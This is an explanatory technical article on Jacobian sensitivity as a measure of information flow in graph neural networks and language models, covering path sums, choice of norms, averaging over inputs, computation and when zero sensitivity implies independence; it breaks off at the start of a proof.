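# Jacobian sensitivity as a measure of information flow in deep networks, and its limits as a diagnostic

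## What is an input-output Jacobian, and why is it read as information flow?

The Jacobian of a function is the table of all its first partial derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes as one input number changes. A deep neural network is a function, so its Jacobian records how strongly each part of the output responds to a slight change in each part of the input. Researchers who study graph neural networks and language models group the entries by position, such as an atom in a molecule or a word in a text, and use the size of the entries between two positions as a measure of how much information passes from one to the other. They read values near zero as a sign that no information passes between them.

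Reading the input-output Jacobian as information flow is a practice older than either kind of network, and there is a good argument for it. But the Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, and the argument doesn't show that the same holds for all changes.

### Nodes, positions and layers

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them, such as atoms and the bonds between them. A graph neural network starts with one vector of numbers per node, for instance the properties of an atom, and each of its layers replaces every node's vector with a new one. Most such networks do this by message passing, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) described using two functions. A message function computes a vector, called a message, from the vectors at the two ends of an edge, and an update function combines a node's old vector with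 the messages that arrive along its edges.

One layer therefore carries an effect across one edge at most. After $r$ layers, a node's vector can depend only on nodes within $r$ steps of it. These nodes form its receptive field, which Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021) write as a ball of radius $r$ in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*. If the network has fewer layers than the distance between two nodes, neither node can affect the other's vector, however the network is trained. Alon and Yahav (2020) call this under-reaching in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*.

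Language models work on a sequence of positions instead. Each position holds a token (a word or a piece of one) and has its own vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, an architecture in which positions affect each other through attention. The model computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The output of attention at a position is a weighted sum of values, with weights that come from comparing that position's query with the keys. A model that produces text from left to right must not use the tokens it has yet to predict, so a causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. Vaswani and colleagues say the mask is needed to "prevent leftward information flow". After just one layer, the receptive field of a position is therefore the position itself and everything before it.

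*A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as message passing on a graph whose edge weights the model computes from each input. This is why the input-output Jacobian can be used to measure information flow in both graph neural networks and transformers.

### Partial derivatives and Jacobian blocks

The partial derivative of $f(x, y) = 3x + xy$ with respect to $x$ is the limit of the change in $f$ divided by the change in $x$, as the change in $x$ shrinks to zero and $y$ stays fixed. It equals $3 + y$. Adding 0.01 to $x$ therefore adds 0.05 to $f$ at $y = 2$ but leaves $f$ unchanged at $y = -3$, so the value of a derivative can depend on where it is taken.

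For a network with $L$ layers, let $x_u$ be the input vector at node or position $u$, and $h_v^{(L)}$ the output vector at $v$. The Jacobian block for output $v$ and input $u$ is the matrix

$$J_{vu} = \frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial x_u},$$

whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of the $i$-th component of the output vector with respect to the $j$-th component of the input vector. The blocks for all pairs together make up the full Jacobian. *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a sequence architecture, defines such blocks twice, once for a single layer and once "end-to-end" for the whole stack. The end-to-end blocks are the ones people want to interpret, and the one-layer blocks are what they consist of.

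Blocks can be very large. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes one-layer Jacobians for language models whose vectors have 4,096 components, so the block for one layer at one position has nearly 17 million entries. The sensitivity of $v$ to $u$ is the norm of the block, for a stated choice of norm.

Changing $x_u$ by a small vector $\delta$ changes the output at $v$ by approximately $J_{vu}\,\delta$. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) describes the Jacobian as the best linear approximation of the network. It gives the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it omits effects that grow with the square of a change or with the product of two changes, which appear in later terms.

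### A block is a sum over paths

The chain rule shows how a change at $u$ gets to $v$. If $z$ depends on $y$ and $y$ depends on $x$, the derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$ is the product of the two separate derivatives. If $x$ affects $z$ through several intermediate quantities, their contributions add up. In a layered network the intermediate quantities are the vectors of the previous layer, so

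$$\frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{w} \frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial h_w^{(L-1)}} \, \frac{\partial h_w^{(L-1)}}{\partial x_u}.$$

The last factor is a derivative of the same kind through one layer fewer. Applying the rule to it again, and so on down to the input, leaves a sum over every path $p$ that starts at $p_0 = u$, moves up one layer at a time and ends at $p_L = v$:

$$J_{vu} = \sum_{p} \; \frac{\partial h_{p_L}^{(L)}}{\partial h_{p_{L-1}}^{(L-1)}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{p_2}^{(2)}}{\partial h_{p_1}^{(1)}} \, \frac{\partial h_{p_1}^{(1)}}{\partial h_{p_0}^{(0)}}, \qquad h^{(0)} = x.$$

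Each path contributes the matrix product of the one-layer blocks along it, with the last layer on the left. A path may stay at a node from one layer to the next if the layer uses the node's own previous vector. If no path leads from $u$ to $v$, the sum is empty, so the block is zero at every input.

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) writes out this sum for a graph network that averages over neighbours. Each factor is a weight matrix, divided by the number of vectors in the average, times a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. The ones and zeros come from the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. Where a ReLU outputs zero, it blocks every path through that component for that input.

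The smallest interesting case has three nodes in a row, $u - w - v$, with one number at each. Let every layer replace a node's number with the average of that number and its neighbours' numbers, and leave out weights and ReLUs. The end nodes average two numbers and the middle node averages three. After one layer,

$$h_v^{(1)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_w + x_v), \qquad h_w^{(1)} = \tfrac{1}{3}(x_u + x_w + x_v).$$

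Since $x_u$ does not occur in $h_v^{(1)}$, the derivative of $v$ with respect to $u$ is 0. The second layer averages $h_v^{(1)}$ and $h_w^{(1)}$, and now $x_u$ arrives by way of $w$. Its coefficient is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. The other two inputs each have two routes:

| Input | Paths to $v$ through two layers | Derivative of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $u \to w \to v$: 1/3 × 1/2 | 1/6 |
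| $w$ | $w \to w \to v$: 1/3 × 1/2; $w \to v \to v$: 1/2 × 1/2 | 5/12 |
| $v$ | $v \to w \to v$: 1/3 × 1/2; $v \to v \to v$: 1/2 × 1/2 | 5/12 |

With a third layer, a change at $u$ can reach $v$ by three routes, because it can stay for one layer at $u$, $w$ or $v$. The routes contribute 1/12, 1/18 and 1/12 respectively, so the derivative rises to 2/9.

In real networks, the Jacobian is still a sum over paths, but the factors along each path are more complicated. Many networks add each layer's input to its output, which is called a residual connection. The layer Jacobian in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* is therefore the identity matrix plus the derivative of the layer's computation, and the identity term passes a change through unaltered. In attention, a change at an earlier position alters the value that later positions receive, and it also alters the attention weights because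 the key changes. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) separates these effects into a value pathway and a score pathway. Before training, the score pathway vanishes in this analysis, and attention reduces to a plain average over the current and earlier positions. Through two such layers, the first of three tokens reaches the last position by three paths, the second by two, and the last token by one.

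### From "no effect" to "no information"

If no change to $x_u$ alters the output at $v$ while the other inputs stay fixed, then no information has passed from $u$ to $v$. Someone who sees the output might still be able to guess $x_u$, but only from another input that happens to resemble it. If the output does respond to a change in $x_u$, some information has passed. Topping and colleagues reason in this way. They describe the trouble with distant nodes as a representation "failing to be affected by" some input feature, and they propose the Jacobian as the formal way to assess it.

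The argument holds for all possible changes, but a derivative describes only infinitesimal ones. In the three-node example the difference is harmless because averaging is linear: adding 0.6 to $x_u$ adds 0.1 to the output at $v$, and adding 600 adds 100. The difference can matter with even a single ReLU. The function $\max(0, x_u - 1)$ has slope zero at $x_u = 0$, so small changes there have no effect, but increasing $x_u$ to 5 raises the output from 0 to 4.

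### Where the measure came from

Researchers began reading derivatives as information flow in the 1990s, in work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and compute each new state from the previous state and the next input. The state at step $k$ can affect the state at a later step $t$ only through the states in between, so the Jacobian of the later state with respect to the earlier one is a single product of $t - k$ one-step Jacobians. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) explain in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* that such a product can shrink towards zero or explode, much as a product of ordinary numbers can.

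People first worried about this because of training, which adjusts a network's weights by following the derivative of its error back through time. That derivative contains the same product, so when the product vanishes, errors at late steps barely correct what the network does at early ones. Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* expresses the derivative between two units $q$ steps apart as a sum over paths. In a fully connected network of $n$ units, this is a sum of $n^{q-1}$ products, or 10,000 for ten units and five steps. The products can have opposite signs, so adding units does not necessarily make the total larger. Hochreiter also argues, from the determinant of the one-step Jacobian, that a vanishing gradient corresponds to vanishing information in the network's internal state.

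Pascanu and colleagues later stated this inference directly. They write that if the product goes to zero, the later state does not depend on the earlier one, so changing the earlier state by some amount leaves the later one the same. Taken literally, this extends a claim about infinitesimal changes to changes of any size. Their next sentence narrows this by attributing the vanishing product to an attractor, a state that the network approaches from anywhere in a neighbourhood of its earlier state. If a change moves the earlier state outside that neighbourhood, the network may end up in a different state.

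A network can retain information about an early input even when its sensitivity to small changes in its early state is close to zero. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, by El Hihi and Bengio, summarises a 1994 analysis by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, which found that a recurrent network stores information reliably only if its state stays near a stable attractor. Near an attractor the one-step derivatives are below one, so their product approaches zero over many steps. Suppose a network holds one bit by settling into one of two attractors, according to an early input. Because this memory resists noise, small changes to the early state would make almost no difference later, and the sensitivity would be close to zero. The later state would still reveal which attractor the input had selected.

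El Hihi and Bengio proposed giving a network several paths between distant time steps, including short ones along which they expected context and training signals to travel more easily. Vaswani and colleagues gave a similar reason for using attention. It connects any two positions in a constant number of steps, while in a recurrent layer the number of steps grows with the length of the sequence.

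Researchers then began to use the derivative itself as a measurement. For image networks, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses the partial derivative of an output unit with respect to an input pixel as its "measure of impact". The effective receptive field is the region where that impact is not negligible, rather than the whole region with a path to the output. A year later, Xu and colleagues applied the idea to graphs to find out how large a neighbourhood a node's vector depends on, partly because a popular graph network did best with two layers and worse with more. Their influence score is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in a Jacobian block. Dividing the scores for one output by their total gives its influence distribution. In the three-node example, this distribution is 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12, which are also the probabilities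 that a two-step random walk from $v$, with the option of staying put at each step, ends at $u$, $w$ and $v$ respectively.

The idea of over-squashing came separately, from Alon and Yahav. They observed that the number of nodes in a receptive field can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the vectors that carry the nodes' messages keep a fixed length. They argued that this compression loses crucial messages from distant nodes. They had no direct way to measure the loss and explicitly asked how one could. Instead, they connected every node to every other in the last layer of existing models, retrained them, and checked whether the results improved.

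In 2021, Topping and colleagues supplied the missing measure of over-squashing by using the Jacobian, and they bounded its size in terms of the graph's structure. They acknowledged in a footnote that Xu and colleagues had used the Jacobian before them. Their measure changed what "over-squashing" meant. Alon and Yahav had used the term for a vector's inability to store everything it receives (capacity over-squashing), whereas a small Jacobian block means that an output barely responds to an input (sensitivity over-squashing). The three-node network shows that the first can occur without the second. Its output at $v$ responds to all three inputs, but a single number cannot store all three: setting $x_u = 6$ and the others to zero gives an output of 1, and so does setting $x_w = 2.4$ and the others to zero. *Position* (2026), which questions whether over-squashing matters much in practice, describes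 the same shift in the literature, from the broad first definition to later work that treats small Jacobian entries between distant nodes as over-squashing in general.

Later work applies the measure to language models. To explain why models retrieve facts poorly from the middle of a long text, Chowdhury uses the norm of the input-output Jacobian as a measure of each position's influence on the last token. Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that the norm directly measures retrieval accuracy.

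## How is sensitivity measured at one input and across many?

In most networks, the entries of a Jacobian block change from one input to the next. Measuring how sensitive $v$ is to $u$ with a single number requires reducing the matrix to a number and either choosing one input or combining the results from many. There are several reasonable ways to do each, and they can give different answers about which of two inputs matters more.

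Write $x$ for the whole input, meaning the vectors at all nodes or positions together. Local sensitivity is the size of the block at one such input,

$$S_{vu}(x) = \lVert J_{vu}(x) \rVert,$$

and global sensitivity is a summary of $S_{vu}(x)$ over a set or distribution of inputs, such as its mean, mean square or maximum. In the three-node averaging network, the derivative of $v$ with respect to $u$ is 1/6 at every input, so the mean and the maximum are 1/6 too. In any linear network the block is the same everywhere. ReLUs and attention weights make it depend on the input, and then local and global sensitivity can be far apart.

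Some papers on graphs use "local sensitivity" and "global sensitivity" differently. *Message-Passing State-Space Models* (Ceni, Gravina and colleagues, 2025) uses "local sensitivity" for the value for one pair of nodes and "global sensitivity" for the largest value over all pairs in a graph. *From Message-Passing to Linearized Graph Sequence Models* (Mathys, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) uses "local sensitivity" for the response to a single node's features. In both papers, "local" refers to a place in the graph. The definitions above follow sensitivity analysis in statistics, where "global" means across the range of inputs.

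### Choosing a norm

Xu and colleagues' influence score, which adds up absolute values, is the entrywise L1 norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm, which Ceni and colleagues use, is the length of the largest output change that an input change of length one can cause. Three blocks with four rows and four columns show how these norms can disagree:

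| Block | L1 | Frobenius | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A single entry of 3, zeros elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Every entry 1/2 or −1/2, rows at right angles | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The identity passes on all four components unchanged, while the second block amplifies one component and drops the rest. The identity has the larger L1 norm but is smaller in the other two norms. The third block is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), which loses nothing, yet its L1 norm is twice the identity's. Unlike the other two norms, which don't change under rotation, the L1 norm depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors.

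Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, note that the L1 norm lies between the Frobenius norm and $\sqrt{IC}$ times the Frobenius norm, for $I$ inputs and $C$ outputs. For a block with 4,096 rows and columns, the two norms can therefore differ by a factor of up to 4,096. The L1, Frobenius and spectral norms all agree on whether a block is exactly zero, but a threshold for "near zero" in one norm means little in another. The literature is inconsistent about which norm it uses. *Non-backtracking Graph Neural Networks* (2023) states Topping and colleagues' sensitivity bound in an L1 norm, while Ceni and colleagues cite the same work for the spectral norm.

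The original definition of the influence score is also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues define it in words as a sum of absolute values, but their displayed formula multiplies the block by a vector of ones on each side, which adds up the signed entries. For a block with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the verbal definition gives 4 and the formula gives 0. Mathys and colleagues adopt the signed formula, but they apply it to sequences that count or average walks on a graph, where no entry is negative and the two definitions agree. The trained weights of an ordinary network have both signs, so the absolute values are necessary. *Bridging Semantics and Structure* (2026), on predicting missing links in graphs of texts, writes the score explicitly as an entrywise L1 norm.

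### Raw values, shares and units

A raw sensitivity of 0.01 to one input is negligible if the output's sensitivities to its other inputs are 5, but dominant if they are 0.0001. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, therefore prefer normalised values, which are the shares in the influence distribution.

But an input's share can fall even when the output's sensitivity to it is unchanged. Suppose we add a direct path to the three-node network that adds $x_v$ to the output at $v$. The derivatives change from (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) to (1/6, 5/12, 17/12), which sum to 2. The derivative with respect to $u$ is still 1/6, but the share of $u$ has halved from 1/6 to 1/12. *Bridging Semantics and Structure* adds a similar direct path for a node's own text features, and claims only that unnormalised influence does not decrease. Shares also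 fail to show a uniform loss of sensitivity, since they stay the same if all of an output's sensitivities shrink a millionfold.

Raw values, however, depend on units. If a feature is a mass in grams, a user can switch to kilograms and multiply the first layer's weights for that feature by 1,000. The network then computes the same output for every object, but its derivative with respect to the feature is 1,000 times larger. Inside a network, multiplying a layer's vectors by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 raises the layer's sensitivity to the input tenfold without changing the final output. More generally, multiplying an output vector by an invertible matrix $M$ turns each block $J_{vu}$ into $MJ_{vu}$. The inverse of $M$ recovers the original vector, so any two inputs that led to different outputs still do.

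Normalising cancels a factor common to all of an output's blocks, but not the effect of changing one feature's units. Suppose an output has derivative 1 with respect to a length at $u$ and derivative 1 with respect to a mass in grams at $w$, so each has a share of one half. If the mass is measured in kilograms instead, its derivative becomes 1000 and the share of $u$ falls to 1/1001. Multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its input removes this dependence on units.

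In the linear recurrence of Ceni and colleagues, the block between two nodes over $k$ steps is a number that depends on the graph times the $k$-th power of a (transposed) weight matrix $W$. Multiplying $W$ by a constant $c$ multiplies every such block by $c^k$, so the shares don't change, and the later state distinguishes exactly the same earlier states. Ceni and colleagues conclude that the model can deal with over-squashing by increasing the norm of $W$. A larger $W$ can keep values clear of rounding error and keep training gradients from vanishing, but it doesn't favour distant nodes over near ones.

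A trained network can lose most of its raw sensitivity without becoming less accurate. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian. The penalty reduced the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%. Part of the reduction could come from smaller class scores, since dividing them all by 30 would divide the norm by 30 without changing any classification. Scale can't explain all of it, because the penalised network also withstood noise and deliberate attacks better, which rescaling the scores wouldn't achieve.

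### Combining many inputs

Take a network with one input number $x$ and the output $f(x) = x^2$, and draw $x$ from a standard normal distribution. The derivative is $2x$, which gives:

| Summary over inputs | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean derivative | 0 |
| Mean absolute derivative | $2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 1.60$ |
| Mean square derivative | 4 |
| Maximum absolute derivative | no upper limit |

The mean derivative is zero because negative slopes on the left cancel positive slopes on the right. The output depends only on $x$, so it would be wrong to read that zero as a lack of influence. Taking the derivative's magnitude at each input before averaging prevents this cancellation.

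Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the Morris method from statistics, which averages the effects of small steps in an input. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) explains this problem and describes the mean square derivative as a later alternative. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) surveys how the mean square derivative also bounds an input's contribution to the variance of the output. In work on graphs, *RIM* (2021) defines its influence score as the L1 norm of the expected Jacobian. Averaging before taking the norm is safe there because influence is a sum of path probabilities, so nothing can cancel, but it would be unsafe in a network with weights of both signs. A signed average can still serve as a typical linear map, as it does in the Jacobian lens for language models,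 but its norm does not measure global sensitivity.

The mean, the mean square and the maximum also treat rare inputs differently. The function $\max(0, x - 3)$ has slope 1 where $x$ is above 3 and slope 0 below, and a standard normal $x$ exceeds 3 with probability about 0.00135. The mean and the mean square of the slope are therefore both about 0.00135, while the maximum is 1. The maximum is the right summary for checking whether an input can ever matter, but it's hard to find by sampling. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 26% chance of containing none above 3.

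If the values are normalised, the order of normalising and averaging also matters. Suppose an output's sensitivities to two nodes are (1, 1) at one input and (0, 8) at another. Normalising first and then averaging gives shares of 25% and 75%. Averaging first gives 10% and 90%, because the second input has larger raw values and so gets more weight.

### Computing it

Software for neural networks can compute useful products with the Jacobian without ever building the whole matrix.

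A vector-Jacobian product starts at the output. The user picks a vector $a$ with one number per output component, and the software differentiates the number $a \cdot h_v^{(L)}$ in one backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training. This pass gives $a^\top J_{vu}$ for every input node $u$. If $a$ is 1 in its first component and 0 elsewhere, the result is the first row of each block $J_{vu}$.

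To compute a Jacobian-vector product, the user picks a small change $\delta$ to the input at $u$, and the software carries the derivative along that direction forward through the layers. This gives $J_{vu}\,\delta$ for every output node $v$.

Either product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. Complete blocks take far more, because an output vector with $c$ components needs $c$ backward passes, and a graph of $n$ nodes needs $nc$. Saber and Salehi-Abari put the memory and time for the full Jacobian on the order of $n^2d^2$, for vectors with $d$ components. For a graph of 151 nodes with 31 numbers per input node and 235 per output node, which is ordinary for the molecules discussed below, the full Jacobian has 166 million entries.

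Random vectors give a cheap estimate of the Frobenius norm. If the entries of $a$ are independent standard normal numbers, the average of $aa^\top$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a^\top J \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J^\top\, \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]\, J\right) = \mathrm{tr}(J^\top J) = \lVert J \rVert_F^2 .$$

Each draw takes one backward pass. Splitting the result by input node and squaring the length of each piece gives an estimate for every block of that output. Hoffman and colleagues instead draw $a$ from the unit sphere, so the estimate must be multiplied by the number of outputs $C$. Their algorithm includes this factor, but their printed formula for the sample estimate omits it. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also gives a version that uses random vectors on the input side. The user can then exclude a direction of change by choosing vectors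 orthogonal to it.

An estimate from a single random projection can be far off. For a block with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the squared norm is 10, but one projection drawn from the unit circle gives anything from 2 to 18. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of projections. One is enough in training, where the errors average out over many examples. Hoffman and colleagues used 100 examples at each step and got nearly the same networks as with the exact norm, with 1.3 times the usual computation in one test and about twice in another. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) also reports no loss of accuracy from using one projection. Measuring one block at one input takes many projections because there are no other examples to average over.

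This shortcut doesn't work for the L1 norm, which is why Hoffman and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm. Bamberger and colleagues, who use the influence distribution, compute a random part of the Jacobian instead. In most of their experiments on molecules and images, they kept all input nodes but only half of the output nodes, half of the input components and half of the output components, or one eighth of the entries. Sampling the input nodes as well biased the results. Saber and Salehi-Abari avoid the Jacobian altogether by assuming a linear network and counting the walks between nodes. On the three-node path with two layers, one walk to $v$ starts at $u$, two start at $w$ and two start at $v$ itself. Their shares, 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, are close to the averaging network's 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. The count is quick and needs no trained model, so it reflects the graph and the number of layers but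 not what a particular network has learned.

A finite-difference check guards against mistakes in any of these computations. It compares $J_{vu}\,\delta$ with the measured change in the output at $v$,

$$\frac{h_v^{(L)}(x_u + \varepsilon\delta) - h_v^{(L)}(x_u - \varepsilon\delta)}{2\varepsilon},$$

while the other inputs stay fixed. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, curvature distorts the result. If it is too small, rounding does: in 32-bit arithmetic, 1 plus 0.00000001 is exactly 1, so the check would report a sensitivity of zero for any function at all. Trying several values of $\varepsilon$ and looking for a range where the answer settles avoids both problems.

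Some inputs are discrete and must be made continuous before a derivative can be taken. In their experiments on molecules, Bamberger and colleagues replaced each whole-number code for an atomic feature with a vector that has a 1 in the matching place and zeros elsewhere, then differentiated with respect to that vector. The derivative then measures the effect of a slight move from one kind of atom towards another, though no molecule contains an atom in between.

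### How far away influence comes from

Bamberger and colleagues combine sensitivity with distance to measure how far away the inputs that affect a node are. They begin with linear maps that have one number per node, so that the output at $v$ is $\sum_u L_{vu}x_u$, and require four properties of a range $\rho_v$:

- Only effects on the output at $v$ count.
- If the output at $v$ is a copy of the input at $u$, the range is the distance $d(u,v)$.
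- If two maps involve different pairs of nodes, the range of their sum is the sum of their ranges.
- Multiplying a map by $\alpha$ multiplies its range by $|\alpha|$.

Only one formula satisfies all four. Any linear map is a sum of maps that each copy one input to one output, multiplied by an entry $L_{vu}$. The third property splits the range into one term per entry, the first removes the terms for other outputs, the fourth takes out a factor of $|L_{vu}|$, and the second sets what remains to $d(u,v)$. So

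$$\rho_v = \sum_u |L_{vu}|\, d(u,v), \qquad \hat\rho_v = \frac{\sum_u |L_{vu}|\, d(u,v)}{\sum_u |L_{vu}|}.$$

The second formula, the normalised range, follows from a similar argument with a weighted average in place of the sum. Without normalisation, ten equal interactions with immediate neighbours would have a range of 10. For neural networks, Bamberger and colleagues replace $L$ with the Jacobian, and for vectors with several components they use the influence distribution. The formula is a natural extension to networks, but its uniqueness is proved only for the linear case.

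In the three-node path with two layers, $u$ is two steps from $v$ and $w$ is one step away. The normalised range at $v$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 2 + \tfrac{5}{12}\times 1 + \tfrac{5}{12}\times 0 = 0.75.$$

A third layer raises it only to 0.875, because much of the influence still comes from $v$ itself and its neighbour.

Many tasks need one output for a whole graph, such as a property of a molecule. The first derivatives of that output give one sensitivity per node but no information about how pairs of nodes interact. For example, $x_u + x_v$ and $x_u x_v$ both have derivative 1 with respect to each input at $x_u = x_v = 1$, but the effect of one node depends on the other only in the product. The mixed second derivative, which measures how the sensitivity to $x_u$ changes as $x_v$ changes, is 0 for the sum and 1 for the product. Bamberger and colleagues therefore define the range of a graph-level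 output using the absolute values of the second derivatives in place of $|L_{vu}|$. An output that sums separate contributions from each node has range zero, however large the graph.

The measure was tested on graph networks of different depths, trained on a line of nodes to predict a target built from inputs up to five steps away. The target's true range was 1.33, since most of the weight was on nearby nodes. The measured range of deeper networks approached that value as their error fell, while that of shallow networks stayed below it. The graph-level version behaved the same way. A network with a virtual node, an extra node linked to all others, started with too long a range, which dropped towards the true value during training. At least in these small synthetic cases, the measured range of a network that solves a task nearly perfectly seems to match the range of the task.

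They then turned to the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a set of tasks that researchers use to show that a network can handle distant interactions. The VOCSuperpixels task is to label image patches, and the two Peptides tasks are to predict properties of molecules. They trained six architectures, including a plain message-passing network (GCN) and GPS, which adds attention between all pairs of nodes.

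| Average, in steps along edges | VOCSuperpixels | Peptides-func |
|---|---|---|
| Range of GCN | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| Range of GPS | 9.15 | 19.08 |
| Distance between two nodes | 10.74 | 20.89 |
| Greatest distance in a graph | 27.62 | 56.99 |

On VOCSuperpixels, the architectures with longer ranges performed better, and GPS performed best. On both Peptides tasks, GPS and a pure transformer did worst, while message-passing networks with ranges of about one step did well. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that VOCSuperpixels is to some degree a long-range task and that the Peptides tasks may not be.

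This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because none of these networks solves its task perfectly and the six architectures differ in more than their range. The range of GPS is close to the average distance between nodes in both datasets, as it would be if attention were spread evenly over the graph. GPS may have done badly on Peptides because it averaged indiscriminately, and a network that picked out a few distant atoms might do better. Some later models with long-range connections do improve on Peptides-func, though they also favour near nodes. Mathys and colleagues, however, found that letting information travel further helped a great deal on other benchmarks but brought no similar benefit on Peptides. Attention doesn't force a long range. On Cora, which is known to need only near nodes, a transformer began with a long range and learned one of about a single step.

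Two choices affect how to read these figures. For Peptides, Bamberger and colleagues measured the range of the node vectors before the network pools them into one prediction, partly because second derivatives took too much computation. A range of one step therefore means that each atom's vector depends mostly on nearby atoms, while the prediction still depends on the whole molecule. They also measured distance in steps along edges. With resistance distance, which is shorter between nodes connected by many routes, every architecture, including the transformers, has a range below 1 on VOCSuperpixels.

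## When does zero sensitivity prove that an input is disconnected?

A zero Jacobian block at one input is weak evidence, because the output at $v$ may still respond to larger changes in $x_u$. A zero block at every input usually does prove that $x_u$ has no effect. It doesn't prove that the network contains no path from $u$ to $v$. People use a zero to support claims of different strengths:

- **Structural disconnection:** the network's computation contains no path from $x_u$ to the output at $v$.
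- **Functional independence:** the output at $v$ stays the same whatever value $x_u$ takes, for every setting of the other inputs.
- **Zero sensitivity over a region:** $J_{vu}(x) = 0$ at every input $x$ in some region, which may be the whole domain.
- **Zero local sensitivity:** $J_{vu}(x) = 0$ at one input $x$.

Each claim implies the next. If there is no path from $x_u$ to the output, $x_u$ doesn't occur in the output's formula, so it can't affect the output. An output that is constant in $x_u$ has zero derivative with respect to $x_u$ everywhere, and therefore on any region and at any point. The reverse implications need extra conditions, and the Jacobian alone can never justify the last one, from independence to disconnection.

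### Zeros that follow from the architecture

In the three-node network $u - w - v$, one layer is too few for $x_u$ to reach $v$, regardless of the weights, vector width or message functions. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the LOCAL model from distributed computing, in which every node may send its neighbours messages of any size and compute with what it receives. Even in this model, $x_u$ has reached only $w$ after one round, so nothing at $v$ can depend on it.

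A causal mask also forces zeros in the Jacobian if it is applied before the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. Software usually does this by replacing the scores of later positions with minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, later positions then contribute neither to the weighted sum of values nor to the denominator. If the later weights were instead set to zero after the softmax, then with two positions and scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first position's weight on itself would be $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1} + e^{s_2})$. This depends on the second token through $s_2$, so the Jacobian block would not be zero even though no later value enters the sum.

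*Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), a paper on consciousness, calls any system with a zero Jacobian "inert". In one of its examples, the input is sunlight emitted a minute ago and the output is light now hitting the earth. Light takes longer than a minute to get here, so no change to that input could affect that output. The label is right in this case because the system's structure guarantees a zero Jacobian whatever the input. It would be wrong for $\max(0, x_u - 1)$ at $x_u = 0$, where the derivative is also zero but raising $x_u$ above 1 changes the output.

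### Hidden global routes

Some graph networks look local but aren't. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) state in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* that locality requires each message to depend only on the two ends of its edge, and each update to depend only on the node's own vector and the messages it receives. When both conditions hold, the layer's connections limit which nodes can affect which.

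An edge attribute that depends on the whole graph breaks this condition. In the three-node network, let the attribute of the edge from $w$ to $v$ be $x_w - \bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean over all three nodes, and let one layer add it to $x_v$:

$$h_v = x_v + x_w - \tfrac{1}{3}(x_u + x_w + x_v).$$

The derivative with respect to $x_u$ is −1/3 after a single layer, although $u$ is two edges away. Normalising features by their mean and variance over all nodes and adding a virtual node both create the same kind of shortcut between distant nodes.

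The Jacobian includes such a route only if differentiation covers the step that computes the edge attributes. If a separate script computes and stores them, the software treats them as constants and returns zero for $u$, even though changing $x_u$ in the raw data and rerunning the script changes the output at $v$. To claim that $u$ is disconnected, a researcher therefore has to differentiate the whole pipeline, starting from the raw data. Even then, the node Jacobian omits the effects of the edges themselves. For example, positional features computed from the whole graph's edges let a distant edge affect $v$ without any node's features changing.

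### When zeros prove independence

Many zeros don't follow from the architecture. For these, a theorem about locally Lipschitz functions is useful. The rate of change of such a function stays bounded near each point. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and softmax attention are locally Lipschitz, but networks with jumps are not.

Suppose the output at $v$ is a locally Lipschitz function of the whole input on an open domain, and $J_{vu}$ is zero almost everywhere, that is, except on a set of zero volume. If the domain is convex, or is a product in which the possible values of $x_u$ form a connected set and each can occur with any values of the other inputs, then the output at $v$ is functionally independent of $x_u$ on that domain.

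The proof works along lines:

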